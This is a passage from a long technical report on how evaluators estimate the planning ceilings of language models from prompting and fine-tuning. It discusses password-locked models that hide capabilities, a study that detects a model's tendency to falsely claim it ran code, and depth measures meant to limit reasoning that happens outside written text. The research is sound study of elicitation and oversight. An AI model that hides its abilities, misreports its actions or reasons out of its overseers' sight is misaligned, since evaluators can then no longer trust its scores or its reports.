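Fine-tuning on demonstrations from a weaker model made the locked models better than that model, but they stayed well below their own performance with the password, however many demonstrations were used. This is another way the ordering premise can fail, because a prompt containing the password beat fine-tuning. Poor demonstrations are not a problem on star graphs, where a program generates correct answers, but they could be a serious problem in assessments of expert skills, where the model may be better than the people who write the examples.

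Reinforcement learning, which needs no demonstrations, recovered most of the hidden programming performance. It did much worse on mathematics when the locked model was imitating one that was very bad at it, because the locked model then produced too few correct solutions for training to reinforce.

### Drawing out an ability and teaching a new one

The size of the gap between few-shot and fine-tuned performance depends on whether training only has to draw out an ability the model already has or has to teach it a new one. The model's score before training cannot show which is the case. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a model with a dormant ability and a model without it can get identical scores before training. The difference matters for safety because someone with little data and computing power may be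 able to draw out a dormant ability, whereas teaching a new one usually takes more of both.

The training method also does not settle whether training drew out an existing ability or created a new one. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that training on demonstrations can do more than draw out an ability, and that reinforcement learning does not always create one. Researchers therefore look at how much the training had to change the model.

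One approach is to count the parameters that need adjusting. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, a poster at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, reports experiments that trained only a small random selection of a model's parameters. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and the fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. If a pretrained model scored 40% on a task and full fine-tuning raised this to 80%, recovering half of the gap would mean a score of 60%, and recovering 95% would mean 78%. The same pattern appeared across different kinds of task, model sizes and model families, including reasoning models.

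These are tiny numbers for models with billions of weights. If each parameter is a 16-bit number, 100 of them can store at most 1,600 bits, about 200 characters of text. That seems too little to hold a new skill in programming or mathematics, so most of the skill was probably in the model already. The parameters were also chosen at random, so a better choice might get the same result with fewer.

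However, a small change does not prove that the model already had the ability. The rule "start at the target and follow the edges back" has fewer than 200 characters. A model that can already look up an edge and repeat an operation might need very little more to solve star graphs, even if it had never combined them. Whether this counts as drawing out an ability or teaching it depends partly on the definition. Greenblatt and colleagues say a model has an ability if some reasonable prompt can bring it out, but they exclude prompts that supply the ability themselves, such as a request for a translation with a dictionary attached.

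Donoway and colleagues measure the change in terms of information. They add up how surprised the model is by each correct answer the first time it meets it in training, and then subtract the surprise that would remain if the finished model met the same number of new examples. They call the result the excess description length, or EDL:

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L

Here, n is the number of training examples, ℓᵢ is the model's surprise at the i-th answer just before learning from it, and L is the finished model's average surprise on new examples. In bits, the surprise is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct answer.

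On star graphs with two branches, a model that is guessing gives the right node a probability of one half, so each answer takes one bit to encode. If the model guesses on the first 20 training puzzles and then suddenly solves all the rest, its EDL is 20 bits. If it guesses on the first 5,000, its EDL is 5,000 bits. A model that never learns needs one bit for every training puzzle and would need the same for every new one, so its EDL is zero. EDL therefore doesn't count training that brings no improvement on new puzzles.

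By this calculation, GPT-4o could have learned at most about 100 bits from 100 two-branch puzzles, if it chose among the source's neighbours from the start. For ten branches, where a random guess has a loss of 3.3 bits, the maximum is about 330 bits. After this training, GPT-4o solved five-step puzzles almost perfectly, while the small transformer, trained on 100,000 puzzles for each version, got no further than three steps. GPT-4o therefore probably had most of what it needed beforehand, and training may mostly have connected existing skills.

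The measure depends on the training settings as well as on the model. A model that is still learning the answer format will give correct answers low probabilities early in training, for reasons unrelated to the skill. The measure also requires the probabilities the model gave to the correct answers during training, so outsiders can't calculate it for a model that only the company can train.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, used restricted training to test for hidden behavior. They compared how readily a model learns different behaviors when training can change only some of an adapter's parameters. One of their models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. An earlier large search had found prompts that trigger this, but none that made the model lash out at the user or recommend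 hard drugs.

Kane and colleagues trained the model on examples of each of the three behaviors separately. When they trained only 5% of the adapter's parameters, false claims about running code reached 64% of the level produced by training the full adapter. For the other two behaviors, the figure was 0%. Training too few parameters taught the model nothing, and training the full adapter removed the difference between the behaviors. Success in an ordinary fine-tuning run therefore doesn't show whether the model already had the behavior.

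The method measures what a model tends to do, and all the behaviors were well within the model's abilities. Kane and colleagues did not compare it with other methods in a realistic audit. A similar experiment on star graphs would be informative. Researchers could train a few thousand of Qwen 3-32B's 32 billion weights on five-step puzzles and see whether the model still learned to solve them. For closed models, Google Cloud's choice of adapter sizes is a rough substitute, although even a small adapter typically has many thousands of parameters.

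### When each premise is likely to hold

The ordering premise is most reliable when the test questions have the same form as the training examples, as on star graphs and in the made-up grammars, and least reliable when the model is trained on stated facts and tested on what follows from them. For example, an evaluator who wants to know whether a model could learn to use a new scientific result should not assume that fine-tuning on the paper would work at least as well as putting it in the prompt.

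More training data strengthens one premise and weakens the other. With only a handful of examples, prompting can beat fine-tuning, so the ordering premise needs a reasonably large training set. But in the rewriting experiment and the made-up grammars, fine-tuning kept improving as the data grew and pulled further ahead of prompting. A developer with 100,000 puzzles is therefore more likely than an outsider with 100 to confirm that GPT-5.4's seven steps is a lower bound, and also more likely to find that it is a poor estimate. Xu and colleagues saw small gaps between the two methods even with thousands of examples, which suggests that training helps less on star graphs than on the grammars.

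The comparison also depends on whether the model already has the skill. If it does, and the prompt brings out nearly all of it, both premises can hold because training has little left to add. This is probably true of GPT-5.4 on three- and four-step puzzles, where its few-shot skill was 0.99. If the prompt brings out only a small part of the skill, as with the password-locked models, the ordering premise still holds but the tracking premise fails. If the model lacks the skill, the prompted score mainly reflects how much it can work out from the examples, and the effect of training depends on how hard the task is to learn. An evaluator who cannot train the model cannot tell from a low score at eight steps which of these last two cases applies.

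Finally, evaluators have to decide whether to keep examples in the fine-tuned model's prompt. Vasudeva and colleagues had to keep them, because only the examples indicated which attribute the network should give. Xu and colleagues tested their fine-tuned models without examples on star graphs, where the instructions explain the task. Putting the examples back does not guarantee that a fine-tuned model will do at least as well as the prompted original. In most of the training runs by Park and colleagues, fine-tuning at some point made the model worse at using news in its prompt, although longer training often reversed the damage. An evaluator with training access should therefore test the fine-tuned copy both with and without examples, in addition to prompting the original model.

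## What an undisclosed training history does to the result

An evaluator who cannot train GPT-5.4 usually cannot find out how OpenAI trained it either. Knowing that history would change what the model's score is evidence for, even though the score would stay the same.

### Two models with the same score

Suppose two companies each sell a closed model, and both models reach seven steps on star graphs with three solved examples in the prompt. One company trained its model on millions of graph puzzles, starting with easy ones and working up to deep ones, while the other company's training data contained none. An evaluator who doesn't know either training history can't tell the models apart from this result.

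The practised and unpractised models can both connect a target to its source across seven edges without writing down the nodes in between, so anyone who relies on reading a model's written reasoning has equal cause to worry about both. But only the unpractised model's score shows that a seven-step method can arise without anyone teaching it. The practised model's score shows that a network can build up to seven steps from easier puzzles, which Saparov and colleagues had already demonstrated at much greater depths.

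"Discovery ceiling" can therefore mean two things. On an operational reading, it is the greatest depth a particular model reaches after fine-tuning on puzzles of that depth with only final answers, whatever it learned before. On a causal reading, it is the greatest depth at which a network that was never taught the method can find it through training on final answers alone. Xu and colleagues define their measurement operationally but interpret much of it causally, as when they write that current models cannot discover deep planning strategies "on their own".

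A few-shot score can be a lower bound on the operational ceiling if the ordering premise holds. It bounds the causal ceiling only if the evaluator knows about the earlier training. Without its earlier training on easier puzzles, the practised model might have learned three steps from final answers, or nine, and the evaluator can't tell which from its score of seven.

### Which reading the comparison needs

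The operational reading is enough for someone deciding whether to deploy GPT-5.4. They need to know that the model has its seven steps and that fine-tuning might add more, but not where the steps came from.

Xu and colleagues compare GPT-5.4's seven steps with GPT-4o's five and conclude that scale alone does not substantially improve latent strategy discovery. This causal claim requires the two models to have had similar preparation, or at least to have differed in known ways. The source of GPT-5.4's extra steps also matters for forecasts. If they came from graph puzzles in its training data, a developer could probably add many more steps by adding more puzzles, whereas if they came from size, progress would depend on building larger models.

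The fine-tuned models raise the same difficulty. Training each copy on a single depth keeps easier puzzles out of fine-tuning but not out of pretraining, and the models evidently started with some skill. In all four models that the researchers both prompted and fine-tuned, the discovery ceiling was one step beyond what the model could already do without examples. Four models with such similar scores can't establish a rule, but the result is what we would expect if the models had extended an existing method during fine-tuning rather than found a new one.

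Xu and colleagues do have one result with a known training history. They trained their small transformer from random weights "to isolate strategy discovery from pre-training effects", and it stopped at three steps. This is the cleanest causal evidence in the study, but it comes from a network with 1.6 million weights, and they did not train a large network on star graphs alone. The rise from three steps to GPT-4o's five could therefore reflect GPT-4o's size, its training data, or both.

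A better reply is that any teaching GPT-5.4 received is more likely to have helped than hurt. If its training data included graph puzzles and it still failed at eight steps, the limit looks even harder to overcome. This is a fair reason to doubt that models plan deeply in silence, provided that seven steps is close to the most GPT-5.4 could reach (the tracking premise). But it also weakens the case for using seven as a lower bound on what models can discover without being taught, because if teaching got GPT-5.4 to seven, an untaught model of the same size might have stopped at four.

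### Newer models with more practice

Differences in how models are prepared for a test can account for what looks like a generation of progress. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) studied 56 open base models with 70 million to 70 billion weights. They use "training on the test task" for any practice that brings training closer to a known kind of test, such as adding question-and-answer data to pretraining. They don't regard this as cheating, and they distinguish it from contamination, in which test questions leak into the training data.

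They compared models trained before and after November 2023, around when developers' technical reports began to mention such practices. The tests were MMLU, the large set of exam questions, and GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. To separate the effect of a model's date from the effect of its size and the amount of data, they fitted this equation:

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

A is accuracy, C is the computation used for pretraining, c is the point on the logarithmic scale where scores begin to rise above guessing, and r is the accuracy of guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average advantage of newer models over older ones with the same computation. θ was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

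They then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, which for MMLU was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests and for GSM8K was about 600,000 mathematics problems. The older models, some of which had scored no better than guessing, improved much more than the newer ones, and the newer models' advantage disappeared.

To check the explanation, the researchers deliberately produced the same kind of gap by fine-tuning copies of older models on the practice material and comparing them with the untouched originals. They also changed the format of two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, on which newer models had shown no advantage. The usual format presents each option separately and counts the one to which the model gives the highest probability as its answer. When the researchers listed the options together and asked the model to choose one, as MMLU does, the newer models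 outperformed the older ones.

| Comparison | Test | Gap at first, in points | Gap after the same fine-tuning for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer and older models | MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| Newer and older models | GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| Older models with and without practice | MMLU | 8.6 | 0.6 |
| Older models with and without practice | GSM8K | 22.3 | 0.6 |
| Newer and older models | ARC, options listed | 12.0 | 1.4 |
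| Newer and older models | HellaSwag, options listed | 11.4 | 0.9 |

None of the gaps in the last column was statistically significant. When the researchers gave MMLU without listing the answer options, the newer models' lead on that test also vanished, even without fine-tuning. So the newer models had mostly become better at answering multiple-choice questions and did not necessarily know more.

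Lack of practice also made scoring above chance on MMLU appear to require a larger model than it does. Before the practice, older models did no better than guessing until their pretraining used roughly 10²² arithmetic operations, about as much as a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights. After 64,000 practice questions, the threshold fell to about 6 × 10²⁰, the level of a Pythia model with 410 million weights. A similar lack of practice could explain some of the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 on star graphs.

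After the adjustment, newer models still had a small but significant lead on two harder tests, MMLU Pro and the most difficult MATH problems. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspect that their practice material was a poor match for these tests. MMLU Pro has ten options per question, while the practice questions mostly had four. When they cut MMLU Pro down to four options, the remaining lead was no longer significant. Some of the newer models' lead could still be real progress.

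Developers can prepare a model for a test without copying a single question from it. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method for choosing pretraining documents by their similarity to examples from a benchmark. The researchers score a sample of 10 million documents, less than 0.1% of the pool, and train a classifier to predict the scores of the rest. Even the best-ranked documents were moderately similar to the benchmark examples, at about 0.5 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, so a search for leaked test questions would find nothing wrong with such data.

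### Why the same remedy fails for closed models

The remedy gives every model so much practice that any earlier advantage stops mattering. This requires changing the weights, which outsiders can't do to GPT-5.4. Examples in the prompt are no substitute, since the newer models still led by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K when the models had five solved examples in their prompts.

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, reduced the amount of practice material needed. Their method trains the model by reinforcement learning on a single solved example, then on the test questions without their answers, rewarding the response that the model gives most often. They applied it to a 7-billion-weight mathematics model and to versions that other researchers had fine-tuned to reason better. Before this training, the fine-tuned versions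 led by an average of 27 points, and afterwards the lead almost vanished. The original scores came from different papers, so differences in testing may account for some of that lead. One model, trained on the outputs of the stronger DeepSeek-R1, kept an advantage, so earlier training can add more than familiarity with a test.

This method still updates the weights, so it doesn't help with closed models. Wang and Heckel also found that giving every model the same training is not entirely neutral, because the result depends on the dataset used. When they fine-tuned one small model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets, its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems varied by more than 16 points.

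Star graphs pose a further problem, even for an evaluator who can train the models. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues assume that their practice material brings every model to the point where more practice adds little. A hundred puzzles of a single depth are not enough for that. If GPT-5.4 had learned from puzzles of mixed depth and GPT-4o had not, fine-tuning both on seven-step puzzles would probably leave GPT-5.4 ahead. The evaluator would have to give both models the mixed puzzles to erase that advantage. The result would then show how many steps each model can carry out after good teaching, which is useful to know but is not a discovery ceiling on either reading.

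One part of the study can still be applied to closed models, because changing a test's format requires no training. An evaluator could rewrite each star graph as a story in which people pass parcels to one another, keeping the branches and the number of steps the same. If GPT-5.4's lead over GPT-4o shrank sharply, the lead probably came from practice with lists of edges. If the lead remained, practice with that format would be a less likely explanation, though practice with path-finding in general could still explain it.

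### What the interface hides

The evaluator also depends on the developer's account of how the model runs, including whether GPT-5.4 wrote no reasoning when its reasoning was switched off. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) sent short prompts to 131 endpoints, which are addresses where a provider serves a particular model. Some returned no visible text until the researchers gave the model a reasoning budget, and two Amazon endpoints left the reasoning out of their responses. The study used inexpensive endpoints reached through OpenRouter, so these results are not evidence that OpenAI's setting fails.

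A provider's reasoning token count comes from the same service the evaluator is trying to check. Timing the replies would be more independent. A star with seven branches of three nodes and a star with three branches of seven both have 21 edges, so the two prompts are equally long. If GPT-5.4 consistently took longer on the deeper star, the one with seven-node branches, it would probably be doing extra work before it answered. Server load makes individual timings unreliable, but its effect should average out over a few hundred puzzles given in random order.

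A model can also change while its name stays the same. Fixed version names suggest to customers that the model behind an endpoint is constant, but according to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), providers may change the hardware or software, or modify the model itself, for example to block a new way around its safeguards. Third parties mostly don't check for such changes. The probabilities a model gives to its tokens are sensitive enough to reveal a single step of fine-tuning, but only 23% of the OpenRouter endpoints that responded returned them.

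Chauvin and colleagues therefore developed a method that needs only the model's output. Temperature controls how random that output is, and at the lowest temperature a model should always give its most probable token. But for some prompts, two tokens are almost exactly tied, and the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. A tiny change to the weights breaks the tie, and one of the tokens stops appearing. The researchers find such prompts by sending many random ones three times each and keeping those that produce different answers. In tests on open models, their method told a copy with one step of fine-tuning from an unchanged copy 87% of the time.

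Chauvin and colleagues watched 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight of them. In one case, the provider confirmed in its public log that it had begun serving a different, larger model under the old name. The method can't identify the causes of the other changes, and some may have been harmless software updates. All 53 were cheap endpoints, so the rate for flagship models could be much lower. Still, problems at major developers can go unnoticed. The researchers cite Anthropic's account of faults in 2025 that went undetected for weeks, even though they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak.

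If an evaluator tests shallow puzzles one week and deep ones the next, an unannounced change to the model in between could mean the results come from two different models. Running a few of these tied prompts before and after the evaluation would guard against this. At GPT-4.1's prices, even hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year. The checks can't reveal anything about training that took place before they began.

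Providers can also put their own instructions in a system prompt, which comes before the customer's text. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which altered system prompts changed the behavior of Grok, the chatbot on X. Xu and colleagues wrote a system prompt for GPT-5.4, but they could not have seen any instructions OpenAI added. An added instruction is unlikely to teach a model to plan, but it could change how well the model follows the required answer format.

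### Four histories behind a score of seven

The table shows what a few-shot score of seven would mean if the evaluator knew how the developer trained the model. The last column gives a judgement about the operational ceiling, based partly on the finding that less practised models gain more from fine-tuning.

| Earlier training | What a score of seven would show about discovery from final answers | Likely gain from further fine-tuning |
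|---|---|---|
| Seven-step star graphs only, with final answers only | Training on final answers can find a seven-step method | Small |
| Graph puzzles of mixed depth | Little, because the model could have extended a method it learned on easy puzzles | A step or two |
| Written solutions, with the steps later removed | Little, because the developer taught the method | A step or two |
| Nothing related | Seven is probably a lower bound on the causal reading too | Possibly large |

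Only direct training on seven-step puzzles would mean that the developer has already run the discovery experiment. That history is unlikely for GPT-5.4, because the copies that Xu and colleagues trained directly at a given depth scored close to either 1 or 0 at that depth. GPT-5.4's few-shot skill declined gradually, as the fine-tuned models' skill did on puzzles deeper than those they had trained on. GPT-5.4 may therefore be extending a method it learned on shallower problems.

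It is hard to believe that the models had no related training. Path-finding is a standard exercise in programming courses, and the star-graph puzzle had been public for about two years when OpenAI released GPT-5.4. These problems come in many sizes, so any model trained on a large share of the web, including GPT-4o, seems likely to have seen some mix of depths.

GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o may differ in their training on written solutions. GPT-5.4 is a reasoning model, so OpenAI almost certainly trained it to work through long problems in writing. It is unknown whether such training also improves silent planning, as training that began with written steps did for the small transformer. If it does, GPT-5.4's lead over GPT-4o is partly due to that training and not to scale alone.

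The other four models' small gains from fine-tuning may therefore be a poor guide to GPT-5.4's operational ceiling. GPT-5.4 could gain nothing if it had more preparation than they did, or several steps if it had less.

### Disclosures that would separate them

OpenAI could narrow down the possibilities without publishing its training data. The most useful disclosures would be:

- how many path-finding problems the training data contained, at what depths, and whether the model met the easy ones first;
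- how many of these problems came with written solutions, and whether later training shortened or removed the steps;
- whether anyone selected training data for its similarity to planning tests or its effect on their scores;
- the star-graph scores of the same model after pretraining but before reasoning training, which would show how much the reasoning training added;
- how many tokens the model produces before its answer when reasoning effort is "none", including any that the service discards, and what text the service adds to the prompt;
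- a dated record of changes to the weights and the serving software under each model name.

The star-graph scores from before reasoning training would probably be the easiest to provide, since the developer would need only a saved copy of the model and a few thousand short puzzles. The counts would be harder to get right, because a search for "star graph" would miss programming exercises, family-tree riddles and route-planning questions, all of which can give a model practice in following a chain of links.

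## Upper bounds and estimates without training the model

To rule out GPT-5.4 learning to do ten silent steps, an evaluator needs an upper bound on its ceiling. This means showing that no training file, setting or amount of computing power would get the model to ten, even one that nobody has tried.

An upper bound requires a reason that also covers the cases no one has tried. That reason might come from how the network is built, how similar models behaved, what the training data contained, or how hard a well-equipped team tried before failing. None of these has yet produced a useful upper bound for GPT-5.4, though some have produced estimates.

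### Counting the steps a network can take

A standard transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers before it produces the next one, which limits how much step-by-step work it can do without writing out intermediate steps. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) quantify this limit as opaque serial depth, the length of the longest calculation a model can do without passing through a readable intermediate step.

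To find it, they break the network into elementary operations with at most two inputs each, such as one addition or one multiplication, then look for the longest chain in which each operation needs the result of the one before. Operations that can run at the same time don't lengthen the chain. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but has a depth of three, because four additions can run at once, then two, then one. In general, adding n numbers has a depth of log₂ n, rounded up.

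A circuit is any arrangement of such operations, and different circuits can compute the same function f. The depth of f is that of the shallowest one:

Depth(f) = the smallest value, over all circuits that compute f, of the longest path through the circuit

The definition also limits the size of the circuit. Without this limit, one could replace any network with a table listing the answer to every possible input, which would be shallow but extremely large. For a language model, Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat the input and output tokens as readable and measure the longest path between them.

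Finding the shallowest circuit for a real network is probably impossible in practice. But any circuit that computes the same function gives an upper bound on the minimum depth, and the network itself is such a circuit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues counted the depth of Google's Gemma 3 models by hand and wrote a program that counts it in seconds.

| Model | Upper bound by hand | Upper bound by program |
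|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,662 | 14,856 |

The program's figures are about 28% higher because it misses some shortcuts, but both columns give valid upper bounds. The bounds apply to the longest text each model accepts, though text length makes little difference. For the largest model, doubling the text adds only 20 to the hand count.

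The bound also holds however anyone trains the model, as an upper bound on a discovery ceiling must. Changing the weights changes the numbers in the circuit but not its shape, so a fine-tuned copy of Gemma 3 27B still has a depth of at most 11,662.

### Why the limit is loose on star graphs

The planning depths in Xu and colleagues' study are far smaller, at most eight steps. But the units differ, because following one edge of a graph takes many elementary operations.

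Layer count gives a fairer comparison, and Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers. If following an edge takes about one layer, the model has enough layers to follow 26 edges in sequence, more than three times the greatest depth observed. A network that combines sets of reachable nodes, as Saparov and colleagues' networks did, might need only about ten layers for 1,000 steps. Depth alone therefore rules out almost no star graphs of practical size.

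A limit on a network's depth establishes a limit on its ability only if someone proves that the task needs more depth than the network has. Nobody can prove this for ten-step star graphs and a network as deep as Gemma 3, because much shallower networks already solve path-finding problems with a lookahead of 20. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention tasks that probably need great depth, including planning when the results of each action are uncertain. But the evidence for this depends on unproven, though widely accepted, conjectures and concerns what happens as problems grow without limit, so it doesn't show how large a problem must be before a particular model fails.

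The bound is also loose because it limits what a network could compute with the best possible weights, whereas a discovery ceiling depends on which weights training finds.

A model's size is also a poor guide to its depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ran their program on a mixture-of-experts network, a design that uses only some of its weights for each token. The network had 91 billion weights, with about 11 billion active at a time. Its depth was 4,096, less than half the program's figure for Gemma 3 12B. They conclude that such designs are probably shallower, but the network had only 28 layers, which may explain part of the difference.

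### A measure that fine-tuning leaves alone

Opaque serial depth depends on which steps count as readable. Tokens usually do, but heavy reinforcement learning could make a model's written reasoning impossible to follow. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest testing whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the text, or considering whether training encouraged the model to write like a human. Evaluators could still disagree about whether the text is readable under either method.

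Redwood Research has developed a stricter version called "natural-language-rooted node-separated depth" (NLS depth). It counts a token as a readable step if three conditions hold. The model must first have learned to imitate material that people can understand, such as text or computer code. Its possible outputs must still be the tokens it learned then. Finally, it must not have been modified to use those tokens to encode some other kind of data, such as its own internal states.

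Prompting, distillation and reinforcement learning leave NLS depth unchanged, so a developer can calculate it before training begins. But the measure cannot detect when ordinary training makes the written reasoning unreadable. Redwood Research accepts this limitation because it mainly wants to detect design changes that would let models do far more work that does not appear in their written reasoning.

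For a standard transformer, the approximate formula is:

NLS depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

L is the number of layers, d is how many numbers the network uses to represent each token, and S is the length of the text in tokens. Both logarithms are rounded up. For Gemma 3 1B, with 26 layers, d = 1,152 and S = 32,768, this gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976. Redwood Research's more careful count is 73 for each of the 22 layers that use only nearby text and 79 for each of the four that use all of it. The total is 1,922, before a small addition for input and output.

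Brown-Cohen and colleagues' figure for the same model was 4,490. The two counts differ because Redwood Research counts any function of two 32-bit numbers as a single elementary operation, which merges many small steps. A depth figure therefore means little unless the reader knows the counting rules. Redwood Research advises developers with secret designs to report their model's depth as a multiple of a public model's, with both calculated the same way.

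An outsider can't apply the formula to GPT-5.4 without knowing its number of layers, its width and whether it is a standard transformer. Redwood Research reports that no open model that reasons in text has an NLS depth above 17,000. It would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that, but this is an informed guess rather than a bound. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the computation graph of its current frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's in depth. This helps outsiders judge how depth has changed over time, but they can't get an absolute figure from it without knowing GPT-4's depth.

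An unusual design could make the guess badly wrong. If a model runs all its layers ten times before producing a token, its depth is ten times greater. If it feeds its internal state back into itself for 1,000 steps instead of writing tokens, its depth is 1,000 times greater. A model that can store unreadable memories and build on them later has no fixed limit on its depth. The measure can also be too high. Redwood Research attributes the high figure for one open model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to a flaw in its definition, because the extra depth comes from long chains of very small calculations.

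### Adding the gap seen in other models

An evaluator can get much closer to the observed numbers by using models that can be both prompted and trained. The evaluator measures how many steps training adds to each model's few-shot LPC, then adds that gain to the closed model's score. In the four models that Xu and colleagues tested both ways, training added 0, 1, 1 and 1 steps. GPT-5.4 scored seven, so its estimated trained ceiling is seven or eight. Eight is the better single guess because the average gain was 0.75.

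The eight in "seven or eight" is seven plus the largest gain seen so far, so it is not a firm upper bound. If GPT-5.4 were a random draw from the same population as the four models, each of the five would be equally likely to have the largest gain. The chance that GPT-5.4's gain exceeds the other four could then be as high as one in five. Reducing that risk to 5% would take 19 comparison models, and reducing it to 1% would take 99.

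Xu and colleagues included GPT-5.4 because it was more capable than the other models, so it isn't a random draw. It had also probably had much more training in reasoning. No amount of data from weaker models can guarantee that the pattern continues.

The gains may also be too small, because each trained score is only a lower bound. The prompted score may be too low as well, so adding the two can't produce an upper bound. The estimate also depends on the size of the test, and applying the 100-puzzle standard used for GPT-5.4 to all four models' scores raises it to eight or nine.

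The estimate would improve most with open comparison models that reach six or seven steps when prompted, because the evaluator would no longer have to assume that a gain measured at three or four steps applies at seven. These models should also have been trained to reason, as GPT-5.4 was. Newer open models such as Kimi-K3 may qualify, but nobody seems to have published their star-graph scores, and fine-tuning models of that size is expensive. The evaluator should use the same number of test puzzles and training examples for every model and report each gain separately, since an average would hide an unusually large one.

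### Boundaries fitted to thousands of models

With scores from enough models, an evaluator can fit a curve instead of applying a gap measured on another model. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) gathered the scores of about 7,000 open models on six benchmarks to estimate how well a model can be expected to do after fine-tuning and other later training, given the computing power used to pretrain it. Many of the models were fine-tuned versions of the same base model, so their scores show a range of what later training had achieved from it.

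For each benchmark, they fitted a curve that 98% of the scores should fall below:

q(z) = y₀ + A × σ(a + bz), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Here, z is the logarithm of the pretraining computation. The curve starts near y₀, rises, and levels off at y₀ + A. At 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, it gives 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark. Zhang and colleagues call the curve a capability boundary, but by design about 2% of models should score above it. They chose the 98th percentile instead of the highest score because a few outliers would otherwise determine the curve.

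They tested the curves by fitting them to models from one period and checking them against models from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. This is good evidence that the method works for models similar to those already measured.

In a related analysis of size and release date, Zhang and colleagues estimated that the boundary on the hardest MATH problems for models with 13 billion weights rose from 3% at the beginning of their data to 94% at the end. The models were no larger, so the improvement must have come from better data and training. The early figure was therefore 91 points too low as a limit on what models of that size could learn. On MMLU-Pro, which depends more on stored knowledge, the boundary rose from 15% to 52%.

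Star graphs require very little knowledge, so a boundary for them might well behave like the one for mathematics. Before any later training, base models were already close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but far below it on mathematics and instruction following. The gain from training therefore depends heavily on the task, and an evaluator shouldn't use gains on a knowledge test to predict results on star graphs.

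Extrapolation adds another risk. Zhang and colleagues checked their curves only at levels of computation that both periods covered, and a closed frontier model may lie well beyond the open ones. The data may provide very little evidence of where a curve levels off. For example, two curves of the above form, with plateaus of 60% and 100%, can stay within two percentage points of each other over a hundredfold range of computation, ending at about 16% and 18%. After another hundredfold increase, they would predict 53% and 82%. An evaluator with data from only the first range could not tell which curve was right.

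They also fitted a curve to the performance of closed models with known computation on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. This curve closely resembled a more flexible one fitted to the same data, so the general shape may apply to closed models too. An outsider would have to estimate GPT-5.4's computation before placing it on such a curve.

A star-graph boundary would need many more models than the seven in Xu and colleagues' study, though careful selection could reduce the testing required. Zhang and colleagues got nearly the same curves with about 20% of the full testing budget by choosing models spread across the range of computation. But they used models as other people had trained them, and few developers are likely to have trained on star graphs. Unless the evaluator fine-tuned each model first, the boundary would show how well models perform after general training and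 could lie well below the discovery ceiling.

### A bound that only the data's holder can calculate

Statistics of the training data can also give an upper bound, though so far on a different quantity. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) derive an upper bound on how often a model produces "discoveries", which they define as true statements absent from its training data. The bound depends on the share of facts that appear exactly once in the data.

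A birdwatcher can use the same idea. If most of the species in her notebook appear many times, she has probably seen nearly all the species in the area, but if many appear only once, she has probably missed many others. Similarly, a large share of facts that appear only once suggests that many true facts are missing from the data. A model whose probabilities match the data well will then give more of its probability to statements it has never seen, some of which will be true.

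With a confidence of 1 − δ, the expected probability of a discovery is at most

β × (μ + e + √(3 ln(3/δ) / N))

N is the number of documents, and μ is the number of one-time facts divided by N. e is the calibration error, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from those in the data. β is the highest chance that any plausible but unseen statement is true. If a million documents contain 200,000 one-time facts, e is 0.05 and β is 0.5, then at 95% confidence, at most about 13% of the model's statements would be discoveries.

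The proof assumes that each document contains one statement and that the training data contains no false statements, which is far from true of the web. Uzunoglu and colleagues also prove a lower bound that depends on the same count. When they trained models on chemical formulas and DNA sequences, the models whose data had more one-time facts made more discoveries.

The bound does not apply to how many steps a model could learn to plan. The answer to a star graph problem follows from the edges in the prompt, so a model can work it out without guessing a missing fact. The result is still an example of something a developer could prove but an outsider couldn't, because counting the facts that appear once requires the training data. The developer would have to redo the count if later training added new data.

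### When a failed training run would count

OpenAI could also train GPT-5.4 on deeper puzzles and report that it failed. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* examines whether such a failure should reassure anyone. It uses "elicitation" for a procedure meant to put an upper limit on how well a model will perform in use, and discusses what would have to be true for that limit to hold.

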